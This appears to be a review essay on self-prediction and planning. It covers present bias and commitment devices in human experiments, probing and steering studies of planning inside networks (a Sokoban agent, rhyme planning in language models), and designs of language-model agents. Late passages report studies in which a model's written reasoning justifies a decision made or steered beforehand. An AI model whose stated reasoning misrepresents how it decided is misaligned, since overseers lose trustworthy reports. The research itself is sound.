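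The paper favours evidential decision theory because it lets agents cooperate in cases like this, and because today's learned models estimate how likely one thing is given another but cannot easily predict the effects of an intervention. A causal decision theorist could accept both points and still think that cooperating is a mistake.

The example also supports self-prediction less than it seems to, because the comparison between cooperating and defecting does not depend on q. The agent needs to know how strongly its choice is linked to the other player's, but not how likely it is to cooperate. An embedded agent that plans fully ahead likewise does not use its self-model's forecasts to choose, so they are close to what Levi called a useless epiphenomenon, even though they become accurate under the paper's assumptions.

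The paper's other reason for self-prediction is more convincing, namely that other agents respond to what they expect an agent to do. Suppose a client offers commissions only to agents it expects to finish. An agent deciding whether to turn down other work needs to predict whether the client will make an offer, which depends on whether the client expects it to finish. A causal decision theorist needs this forecast as much as an evidential one does.

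### Forecasts that narrow a search

Practical programs use self-prediction mainly to reduce computation. Catt and colleagues cite as examples AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, and MuZero, which also learns its own model of the game. Each program has a learned policy that suggests promising moves. A search starts from these suggestions and usually finds better moves. Training then adjusts the policy to predict the moves the search selected, so the next search starts from a better prediction.

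Forecasting likely moves can greatly reduce the number of sequences a planning agent has to search. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences of four moves. If the forecast narrows each turn to three plausible moves, only 3⁴ = 81 remain.

Unlike Self-AIXI's forecast, this one affects the present choice, because it also covers the moves the program could make now. The program spends less time on moves it will probably not make, much as Rabinowicz suggests agents should do with their options. This has the same drawback as his suggestion, since the search may overlook a good move to which the policy gives a low probability. But the program still compares the moves it examines by their expected results, so a move's probability is not itself a reason to play it.

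Catt and colleagues ran a small test of self-prediction in five simple games and mazes. Two agents each simulated 500 possible futures before every decision. One filled in its later actions at random, while the other used a self-model that it learned as it went along. Over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps, the agent with the self-model earned more reward per step in three of the tasks:

| Task | Random later actions | Self-model |
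|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.00 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.50 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The agents did about equally well at a simple form of poker and at rock-paper-scissors. Catt and colleagues ran each agent only once per task, and both agents searched, so the test doesn't show that a forecast can replace a search. The first agent also relied on the assumption that it would later act at random, which was far less accurate than what the second agent had learned about itself.

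## Whether people can hold to plans, and when they bind themselves

Self-AIXI may mispredict its later choices, but its goals stay the same. People's preferences, like those of Strotz's spendthrift, often shift as a task gets closer. Economists have tried to measure this shift and how much of it people expect, often by paying participants to do dull work.

### Present bias and what people believe about it

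The standard model adds one number to ordinary discounting. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, writes the value of a series of outcomes as

U_t = u_t + βδu_{t+1} + βδ²u_{t+2} + βδ³u_{t+3} + …

Here u_t is how good period t is, and δ lowers the weight of each further period by the same proportion. The new number, β, lowers the weight of all periods after the present one. An agent is present-biased if its β is below 1. The agent that faced the commission with delayed payment had β = 0.5 and δ = 1.

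Suppose β is 0.7, δ is 1, and a task costs 10 tomorrow and pays 12 the day after. Today the cost and the payment both lie in the future, so the task is worth 0.7 × (12 − 10) = 1.4. Tomorrow the cost will be immediate and the task will be worth −10 + 0.7 × 12 = −1.6, so an agent that plans today to do the task will not want to do it tomorrow.

Whether the agent foresees this depends on β̂ ("beta-hat"), the value of β that it believes it will have. It expects to do the task only if −10 + 12β̂ is at least zero, which requires β̂ to be at least 5/6. If it expects to refuse, it has a reason to precommit, or restrict or penalise its own later options.

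| β̂ | What the agent thinks the task will be worth tomorrow | What it expects to do | The most it would pay today to bind itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | The task | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.2 | The task | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | Refuse | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | −1.6 | Refuse | 1.4 |

An agent with a β̂ of 0.85 knows about half of its bias but acts as if it knew of none.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, showed that false confidence can also lead a person to pass up a good option because she plans to do something better that she will never do. Suppose an agent with β = 0.7 and β̂ = 1 can do one of two jobs. The small job costs 1 and later pays 5, and the large job costs 10 and later pays 20. Both payments fall by 1 for each day of delay. If only the small job is available, the agent does it immediately, since that is worth 2.5 and waiting a day is worth 2.1. If both are available,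 it prefers to do the large job tomorrow, which is worth 0.7 × (19 − 10) = 6.3. It reasons the same way the next day, and keeps waiting until neither job is worth doing.

But an accurate forecast can also leave an agent worse off. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) found that when the reward is immediate, people who know about their bias tend to act too soon. Say an agent with β = 0.7 can take a treat worth 10 today, 13 tomorrow or 17 the day after. Tomorrow it will prefer 13 at once to 0.7 × 17 = 11.9. A sophisticated agent foresees this, values waiting at 0.7 × 13 = 9.1, and takes the 10 today. A naive agent plans to wait for the 17 but takes the 13 tomorrow.

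In the model, the agent always does what it prefers at the time, so it cannot be resolute. A resolute agent would do the task without paying anyone to make it do so. Someone who turns down a chance to bind herself may therefore be naive, or she may be resolute and correctly expect to follow through. Researchers have to compare what people predict with what they do to tell which.

### Deadlines that people set for themselves

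The best-known evidence that people foresee their own weakness comes from *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), in which Ariely and Wertenbroch studied 99 professionals taking a course at MIT. Each had to write three short papers. One section of the course had evenly spaced deadlines. In the other, students chose their own deadlines and lost 1% of a paper's grade for each day it was late. Handing in early earned them nothing, so a student without self-control problems should have picked the last day for all three, but only 27% did. On average, the students set their deadlines 42, 26 and 10 days before the end of the course.

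The students who chose their own deadlines got lower grades than those with assigned deadlines (85.67 against 88.76). Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people know they procrastinate but don't choose the deadlines that would help them most. However, they assigned whole class sections, rather than individual students, to the two arrangements.

Their second experiment did assign individuals to conditions. Sixty people had three weeks to proofread three meaningless texts, for 10 cents per error found, minus $1 for each day late. On average, people found 136.1 errors with evenly spaced deadlines, 103.5 with self-imposed ones, and 69.6 with a single deadline at the end, according to a working paper by Ariely and Wertenbroch (2001).

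This result has not held up. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people and doubled the payments and penalties. Around 90% of those who could set binding deadlines did so, but the type of deadline made no significant difference to errors found, days late or earnings. Fewer than half of the participants handed in all three texts, whereas the original paper mentions no dropouts. A nearly identical experiment with 120 people the year before had similar results. *Psychological Science*, which published the original study, published the replication in 2026.

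Hyndman and Bisin did not have the original instructions and ran their experiment more than 20 years later, so the two experiments differed in some ways. But they also noticed an inconsistency in the original payments. By the working paper's figures, the average participant in the single-deadline group found 69.6 errors and was 12 days late in total, and so should have lost about $5. Ariely recalled that the question of participants losing money never came up.

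Other studies suggest that deadlines can make people less likely to finish. Hyndman and Bisin describe an experiment by Burger and colleagues in which people could earn $95 by logging 75 hours of study over five weeks. Over 60% of those without intermediate deadlines succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who had to complete a share of the hours each week. A deadline takes away the chance to do the work later, when it might be easier.

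The finding that people are willing to set themselves deadlines did replicate, which is some evidence that they expect to put things off. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an experimenter who offers people a choice of deadlines also hints that a sensible person would choose some. People seem not to know, however, whether a given deadline will change what they do.

### Savings accounts that lock

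*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a study in which a Philippine bank offered 710 clients an account they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or balance of their choice. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction on withdrawals was its only attraction. Of these clients, 202 (28.4%) opened one.

Before the offer, the researchers asked clients whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and then whether they would prefer 200 in six months or 300 in seven. Over a quarter chose the smaller sum in the first case but the larger one in the second, as present bias predicts. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account. Among men the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

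After a year, the average balance of clients who received the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than the control group's, a difference equal to 81% of what they had held at the start, though the estimate is imprecise. Ashraf and colleagues also sent marketers to encourage a third group to save, without offering the account. The difference in average balances between that group and the clients with the offer was not statistically significant, but clients with the offer were more likely to have increased their savings at all.

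Half of the accounts received no deposits after the opening one. The lock prevented withdrawals, but clients still had to choose later whether to deposit more. They could have arranged automatic transfers in advance, but only two of the 202 did. Many may have had no regular balance to transfer from. Still, a client who correctly predicted she would make no further deposits would have had little reason to open the account.

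A later Philippine experiment, *When Commitment Fails*, tested an account that required regular deposits and let clients set their own penalty for default. Average savings rose a good deal, but more than half of the clients who took the account defaulted.

Partial self-knowledge could explain this. Suppose the agent in the table with β̂ = 0.8 has a true β of 0.7. It thinks the task will be worth −0.4 tomorrow, so it signs a contract that charges 0.5 on the spot if it refuses, and expects this to be enough. Tomorrow the task turns out to be worth −1.6, so it refuses and pays the 0.5. A penalty of more than 1.6 would have held it to the task. If it had known nothing about its bias, it would have signed nothing and been better off.

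### Predicted work and actual work

Measuring the shift in preferences directly requires something that people cannot save or borrow as they can money. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) used effort. Students at Berkeley chose how to divide tasks, either transcribing blurry Greek letters or clearing rows in Tetris, between two dates a week apart. When the earlier date arrived, they divided the tasks again, and a random draw decided which choice would count.

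A week ahead, the 80 students in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier date. When that date came, they assigned it 24.1, about 9% fewer. The estimated β was 0.89 for effort and close to 1 for money.

In the fourth week, the students could choose to have their advance decision count with a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1. When this was free, 59% chose it. These students had earlier postponed an average of 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 for those who refused. The people who most needed to bind themselves were therefore more likely to do it, which suggests that they had noticed their tendency to postpone work. But they had already been through one round of the experiment, so they may have been relying on their record rather than any special insight into themselves.

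In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), 100 people chose over seven weeks how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, immediately or on later dates. They also predicted what they would choose when the later dates came. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives a β of 0.83. According to a summary on Rabin's website, they understood only 9–18% of their bias. That corresponds to a β̂ of about 0.97 or 0.98, which is far too high for most people to see a need to bind themselves.

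A more recent study found that people were better at predicting their own choices. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment online over three days. Participants chose 4.2 fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one, and predicted a difference of 3.1, so on average they foresaw about three quarters of the shift. Estimates of β for effort ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, and estimates of β̂ from 0.80 to 0.88. Since the threshold in the example is 5/6, some agents in this range would give something up to bind themselves, and others would confidently plan to do the task and then refuse.

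These two results are hard to reconcile. Earlier studies had assumed that people are equally biased about effort and money, but when Cerrone and colleagues applied this assumption to their own data, people looked more self-aware, not less. Their participants predicted choices only a day or two ahead, which may be easier than predicting further ahead. Only 80 people remained after exclusions, and in the simplest analysis the gap between predicted and actual bias was not statistically significant.

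Paying people for accurate predictions gives them a reason to do what they predicted, a problem Rabinowicz raised about bets on tomorrow's run. Cerrone and colleagues kept the reward for accuracy at 20 pence so that participants couldn't use it to bind themselves. Augenblick and Rabin had varied theirs at random between $0.25 and $8.25 and found no sign that it affected predictions or later choices. The problem is real in principle, but it seems not to have distorted these experiments much.

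Cerrone and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Fedyk, who found that people predict other people's present bias better than their own. Strotz compared a person's later selves to other people, and Fedyk's participants could have predicted their own behavior better if they had predicted it as they would someone else's.

### Why so few people pay to bind themselves

People rarely pay to bind themselves, although some should be willing to if they foresee even part of their bias. In the Berkeley experiment, 91% of students preferred to stay flexible when commitment cost 25 cents, and 90% preferred commitment when they received 25 cents for it, so most apparently chose whichever option left them with more money.

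However, both the prices and the amount of work involved were small. Students had moved about 2.5 tasks from one week to the next, and each task took them less than a minute. A student who knew exactly what she would do might still not pay 25 cents to prevent it. Augenblick and colleagues are also wary of drawing strong conclusions from the prices.

Uncertainty also makes flexibility valuable. Suppose that the task in the example has a probability u of costing 20 instead of 10, perhaps because the agent falls ill. An agent that has bound itself must do the task anyway, so binding itself is worth

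0.7 × (2 − 10u).

With u = 0.1, this is 0.7, half its previous value. Once u reaches 0.2, even an agent that knows its β exactly should not bind itself.

A more serious doubt is that many people who accept commitments may not be trying to restrain themselves. In an experiment reported in 2022, Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered gym members contracts that rewarded them only if they went often enough. Many accepted, and they did exercise more. But about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. Few people can have wanted both restraints, so some probably accepted out of confusion or to please the researchers.

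Cerrone and colleagues cite another finding from that study, that making people more aware of their bias reduced their demand for commitment. This makes sense if some people had expected a weak contract to work, but it is surprising if self-aware people are the ones who want commitment. The agent that signed up for a penalty of 0.5 would refuse to sign once it learned that its β was 0.7, because it would expect to pay the penalty.

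People may also mispredict their choices for reasons other than present bias. An experiment by Matthew Gibson and co-authors found that present bias alone could not explain their participants' inconsistency. The results fitted optimism, such as expecting to have more free time than one will. An optimist sees no need to bind herself, even if she knows how she weighs the present against the future. But she can learn from her record, and the researchers suggest that showing people their past choices can reduce procrastination.

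Other people impose much of what binds us to our plans. *Private Paternalism the Commitment Puzzle and Model Free Equilibrium* (2018) gives the example of the workplace, where employers set the hours and the pace. It builds on an argument by O'Donoghue and Rabin that firms which care about their reputation as employers may offer incentives that keep naive workers from procrastinating. Such a worker may reliably carry out long plans without having predicted that she would need the help, so her record would be a poor guide to what she would do on her own.

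### Willpower as self-prediction

People often keep to plans without contracts or employers, and none of this explains how. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued since the 1970s that willpower is a form of self-prediction. On his account, a person trying to give up smoking takes today's choice as evidence about later ones. If she smokes now, she will expect to smoke tomorrow as well, so one cigarette puts her whole prospect of quitting at risk.

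Suppose the task with β = 0.7 will come up on ten later occasions. Each of these is worth 1.4 to the agent today, because its costs and payments all lie in the future. Let d be how much more likely the agent thinks it is to do each later task if it does today's. Doing today's task is then better than refusing by

−1.6 + 10 × 1.4 × d = 14d − 1.6,

which is above zero if d is more than about 0.11. With d = 0.2, for example, it is 1.2, and the agent does the task without anyone binding it.

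Ainslie calls the process recursive because d depends on how the agent expects its later selves to reason. If it expects them to see its record as worth protecting, d is large, so it does the task and adds to the record. If it expects them to give up no matter what it does now, d is zero, so it refuses, which confirms its low opinion of itself. Both expectations are self-supporting, like those of the agent in Hoboken that could become sure of staying or of leaving.

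The theory explains some familiar features of self-control. A person can excuse a lapse by deciding that today is an exception. Smoking at a wedding is weak evidence about what she will do on ordinary days, so d is small. Clear rules make such excuses harder, which may be why some people find it easier to give up drinking than to drink a little. A single lapse can also do much more harm than its immediate effects, because it lowers the person's confidence that she will resist next time.

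Ainslie's agent is consistent with the crowding-out thesis. It compares what it would do later if it did the task today with what it would do later if it refused. Levi allowed conditional forecasts of this kind, and they require no credence about what the agent will do today. A causal decision theorist might still object that if today's choice only reveals what sort of agent is choosing, the agent has no reason to do the task for the sake of that evidence. The objection fails if doing the task encourages the agent's later selves when they look back on it, because today's choice then helps to cause the later ones.

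Ainslie's theory has some experimental support. In 2001 Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello had students choose between a smaller reward immediately and a larger one a week later, five weeks in a row. Students were more willing to wait when they had to choose for all five weeks at once. Students who chose week by week were also more willing to wait, though to a lesser degree, after a suggestion that their present choice might indicate what they would choose later. Choosing for all five weeks at once binds students in advance, so only the smaller effect bears on Ainslie's theory.

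On Holton's account, a resolution works by keeping the person from reconsidering. Ainslie's agent, by contrast, recalculates when the temptation comes, and resists because it has counted the later occasions too. If d is only 0.05, an agent that recalculates gets −0.9 and gives in, whereas one that does not reconsider does the task. Reminding people of what today's choice implies for the future should therefore help them if Ainslie is right, but may hurt them if Holton is right, because it prompts them to reconsider.

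The effort experiments do not settle whether people hold to their plans, because they made people choose again. Augenblick and colleagues asked their students to divide the tasks afresh on the day, without showing them their earlier answers. The students knew from the start that this would happen, so their first answers were hardly resolutions. The measured β shows how far people's preferences move when they are asked again, but not how often they would have kept to their plans if nobody had asked.

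Like the agent that could hire a supervisor, Holton's agent needs a forecast before temptation arises, to decide whether a contract is worth paying for and how large the penalty should be. It does not need one at the moment of temptation.

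## Whether trained networks represent their later actions in advance

Programmers decided how the planners described earlier would treat their later actions. Nobody makes that decision for a network that learns only from reward, or only by predicting the next word, so if it represents its later actions, it learned to do so in training. Researchers can look inside the network for anything that corresponds to an action it has not yet taken.

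### Reading activity and changing it

A neural network turns its input into an output through layers of numbers called activations. Researchers use a method called probing to test whether an agent's activations carry information about its later behaviour, such as whether it will finish a commission. They record the activations in many cases, note what the agent later did, and train a simple classifier to predict the behaviour from the activations. The classifier is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself rather than detect it in the activations.

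A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, although the task requires no planning. If an agent tends to abandon badly paid work, a probe could predict when it will do so from activations that encode only the fee.

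Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing its activations while it runs and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. In steering, they add a set of numbers that represents a different value of the variable, such as "will abandon" instead of "will finish". In activation patching, they copy in activations from a run on a different input. They also need a control, such as a random change of the same size, because any large disturbance may alter behaviour.

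### A network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that plays Sokoban well after learning from reward alone. Unlike MuZero, it has no separate component for predicting what a move will do.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of this type on 8-by-8 grids with four boxes. For each square, they probed for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. Both answers depended on what the agent did later, so they could label the squares only after the game was over.

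The probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, but did far better than probes given the board itself. Together, their readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The network normally runs through its layers three times before each move. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five moves, giving it 15 extra runs, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved.

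Bush and colleagues then built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers steered the network toward "never" on the short route and toward the first step of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when the network was steered in random directions instead.

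| Layer changed | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random controls succeeded surprisingly often and varied widely between runs, so the evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer. In the third layer, the difference from the random controls is large for both kinds of route.

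*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a network of the same design builds its routes. The network stores 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and 59 of them hold routes directly. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous move, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

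The connections between channels extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can form. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the connections that extend routes, which enabled a network trained on 10 by 10 grids to solve a 40 by 40 level.

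They also showed that probes can mislead even when the network uses the information the probes detect. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement produced the intended move in 53.2% of trials, while steering with a probe for the same movement produced it in only 20.7%. The probe had given some weight to channels that varied with the route but did not control it.

### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

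A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and it writes one token at a time. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues asked whether models also "pre-cache", meaning that they do some computing early because it will help with later tokens. A model could do this without having chosen any particular later word.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, sometimes represents a particular word before writing it. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To study how, they built an approximate copy of the model out of features, which are units that tend to stand for a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model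 had written any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, suppressing the feature for the rhyme itself produced "jaguar". Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, intervening at any token other than the line break had no effect. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

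Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning, in which a model's representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, from backward planning, in which the same representation shapes the words leading up to that word. They tested both with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the noun. Of the five Qwen-3 models they tested, the largest got "an" right over 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off features for the coming noun made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", strengthening those features made "an" more likely.

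They found much less backward planning in couplets. Steering the larger Qwen-3 models toward a new rhyme often changed the last word, but the rest of the line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line did. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found more evidence of backward planning in tests of 23 models, including some from the Qwen-3 family. They steered each model toward a new rhyme at the end of the first line and let it write the second. They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in that word again. The model chose the new rhyme more often than chance, and about as often as it recovered the original rhyme in unsteered couplets.

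These results are compatible because the two tests used different standards. Maar and colleagues asked whether a line favours its rhyme at all, whereas Hanna and Ameisen asked whether it favours the rhyme more than a line written for a different rhyme does. Hanna and Ameisen also kept steering while the model chose the last word, so the steering may have produced the new rhyme regardless of the words before it.

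Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a clear case of information that models encode but don't use. In the largest models of three families, probes at the line break of a couplet could predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In the other 13 models almost none did, because they took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line.

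This makes some of Maar and colleagues' evidence harder to interpret. In most of their models, steering worked only at the last word of the first line. A model that keeps referring back to that word can adjust each new word to suit the rhyme without having already chosen the word that will end the next line.

### How far ahead the encoding reaches

Exact words are hard to predict more than a few tokens ahead. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted words eight tokens ahead no better than guesses based on how common each word is. Probes can do well at shorter distances. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that when a model is about to choose between "a" and "an", a probe's top five guesses for the following word agree with the model's own about 90% of the time.

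Less specific properties of the text can be predicted much further ahead. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), probes predicted the types of upcoming events in a story, such as a social event or a change in the world, and beat a simple baseline at least four events ahead in all four models. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that models encode roughly how much text they have left to write. But the probes in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave inconclusive results about planning over long stretches.

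Predicting later text is also easier than solving a problem several steps ahead. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested whether models could find a path through a network of points without writing out any intermediate steps. GPT-5.4, the most capable model tested, planned at most seven steps ahead.

Some models encode a decision before they write the reasoning that supposedly leads to it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often tell before a model started reasoning whether it would use an outside tool, such as a search engine. Steering this early signal reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the task, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

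Other models seem to decide while they reason. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model to reason about whether to intervene, and the model's decision became easy to read only near the end of its reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a probe predicted the answers of GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, very well on one set of questions before the model had produced any reasoning. But steering barely changed the answers, so the early signal probably didn't determine them.

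These findings are compatible with the crowding-out thesis. A probe predicts the network's action from the outside, like the phone that predicts what Liu and Price's guest will have for breakfast. Where steering reverses the decision, the signal resembles an early leaning toward one option, and Liu and Price accept that a deliberating agent can have such a leaning.

### Telling a plan from a forecast

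When a network encodes a later action, the encoding could be a plan, which helps bring the action about, a forecast of what the agent is likely to do, or both. Intervening on the encoding can help researchers tell which it is, but only if they look at the right behaviour.

Suppose an agent finishes one in five of the commissions it accepts, and a researcher finds activations that encode whether it will finish. Before the agent decides whether to accept a commission, she changes these activations from "no" to "yes". If they are a plan, the agent should finish a larger share of the commissions it accepts. If they are only a forecast, it should accept more commissions, because accepting now looks worthwhile, but still finish only one in five. A change in how often it accepts would therefore show that the agent uses these activations, but not that they are a plan.

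A second test changes the agent's behaviour without intervening on the encoding. Suppose an agent always finishes its commissions until a fault makes it drop half of them at random. Accepting a commission is still worth 15 × 0.5 − 5 = 2.5 on average, so the agent should keep accepting and planning to finish. Once the agent has experienced the fault, a forecast of finishing should fall to 0.5, while a plan should still specify finishing. If the encoding stays at "finish" while a separate signal falls to 0.5, the agent has both a plan and a forecast.

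The Sokoban network passes the first test for a plan because the agent follows routes that researchers insert. Claude 3.5 Haiku also passes when it ends a line with an injected word. In both cases, the encoding could also be a forecast. Every move in Sokoban has a fixed result, so a plan that the agent carries out is also an accurate forecast.

One observation by Bush and colleagues is some evidence that their network represents a plan rather than a forecast. The network formed routes for boxes even on boards with the agent removed. Nothing could push those boxes, so a correct forecast would have shown no pushes on any square. But the network had not trained on such boards, so the routes may have been incorrect forecasts.

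### Why a world model is not a self-model

The connections that extend routes in the Sokoban network encode where each move leads, so the network contains part of a world model even though nobody built one in. Richens and colleagues proved that every sufficiently capable goal-directed agent must contain a world model in some form.

Suppose a machine starts 70% of the time when a robot presses a button. An outsider could extract this probability from the robot's choices. The outsider tells the robot to press the button 50 times, aim for either at most k starts or more than k, and show by its first move which it is aiming for. If k is 20, a competent robot aims for more than 20. As k rises, the robot switches to aiming for at most k at about 35, which gives the outsider an estimate of 35/50 = 0.7. The robot may never have represented the number 0.7, but it could not choose well for every k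 unless its policy depended on that probability.

The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can see completely, whose rules don't change, and in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent's failure rate stays below some limit for every goal up to a given length. Richens and colleagues tested a similar method on agents that violated this last assumption by failing completely at some goals. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model of a random environment with 20 states, as long as the agents did well on average.

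The theorem, like a successful probe, does not show that the agent uses the information. The information also does not include the probability that the agent will finish a commission, because finishing is an action and a world model takes actions as inputs.

An outsider who has both the policy and the extracted world model can combine them to forecast what the agent will do. The agent could do the same, but the theorem does not require it to. The theorem can apply even to agents that often fail. If an agent is a fifth as likely as an ideal one to reach its goals, and can handle goals with up to 51 parts, the world model's estimate of a transition probability of 0.5 is off by at most about 0.22, compared with 0.1 for an ideal agent. Such an agent could model its client well without representing its own tendency to give up.

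The theorem covers a failure to finish if stage 2 of the commission is drawn as a chance node, as when a power cut stops the work. The probability of a power cut then belongs in the world model. If the agent chooses to stop, stage 2 is a choice node, and the theorem does not imply that the agent has any estimate of how it will choose.

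## Whether written plans fix what language-model agents do

Researchers had to probe the Sokoban network to see the routes inside it, but a language-model agent can write its plan out in words. Such an agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to write a command, runs the command, and adds the result to the context window, which is the text the model reads before writing its next command. A plan written there resembles the plans that Bratman's agents rely on, but nothing forces the model to act on it.

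### One bug, three ways to work

Suppose an agent has to fix a program that crashes when a user leaves the date field empty. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual plan for such work: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and check the patch.

An agent that plans everything first might decide to open the date parser, write a test with an empty date, make the parser accept empty input, and rerun the test. It then works through this list. The list explicitly represents the agent's later actions, but as instructions, and includes no estimate of how likely the agent is to follow them. Because the list also makes no allowance for surprises, the agent patches the parser even if the test shows that the fault lies in the form that calls it.

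An agent that chooses step by step decides what to do next only after seeing the last result. Many such agents use a format called ReAct, in which the model writes brief reasoning before each action. The reasoning may mention later steps, but it doesn't have to. The agent might spot a suspicious line in the parser, change it and submit the patch without writing a test.

An agent that replans begins with the same list as the first agent. When the test points to the form, the agent rewrites the remaining steps. It always has an explicit list of later actions, but, as in receding-horizon replanning, the list does not include the revisions it will make.

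An agent that works step by step should never do worse than one that plans first, because it could write a complete plan before acting and then carry it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, proved this for their set of 50 planning tasks, given enough steps. In practice, the best whole-plan system solved 78% of the solvable tasks, while the best step-by-step system solved 40%. Most failed step-by-step attempts ended with an action that the rules did not allow at that point. The step-by-step agents seldom checked the current state before acting, and they did not make up for this by planning first.

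### Choosing by predicted outcomes

In a fourth design, the agent simulates candidate actions before taking one. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes the usual setup: the agent selects an action, and a language model acting as the world model predicts the consequences. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that one family of these agents looks only one or a few steps ahead, and that WebDreamer, a member of that family, did worse when it looked further.

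In October 2026, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, presented an agent of this type. At each step it does the following:

1. It proposes up to eight actions.
2. A world model predicts what the agent would observe immediately after each one.
3. An evaluator gives each predicted result a cost from 0 to 100, based on progress and risk.
4. Each action gets a weight proportional to exp(−cost/10).
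5. A final call to the model reads the predictions and weights and picks an action, which may be a new one.

For example, costs of 10, 20 and 40 give weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The agent also keeps notes on what worked, what failed and how the environment behaves, and consults them on later steps and tasks.

Lu and colleagues tested it on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld and 90 simple experiments in ScienceWorld, both text-based simulations. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt.

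| Model | ALFWorld, ReAct | ALFWorld, new agent | ScienceWorld, ReAct | ScienceWorld, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 20.1 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.9 | 28.4 | 34.4 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.8 | 64.9 | 52.2 | 56.7 |

Comparing alternatives accounts for only part of the gain. With Gemma, the agent still solved 60.4% of the ALFWorld tasks when it proposed a single action at each step, and 56.7% with eight proposals but no notes. Much of the benefit may come from making the model examine an action and its likely result before acting. This takes about 6.7 seconds per step, compared with 0.5 for ReAct.

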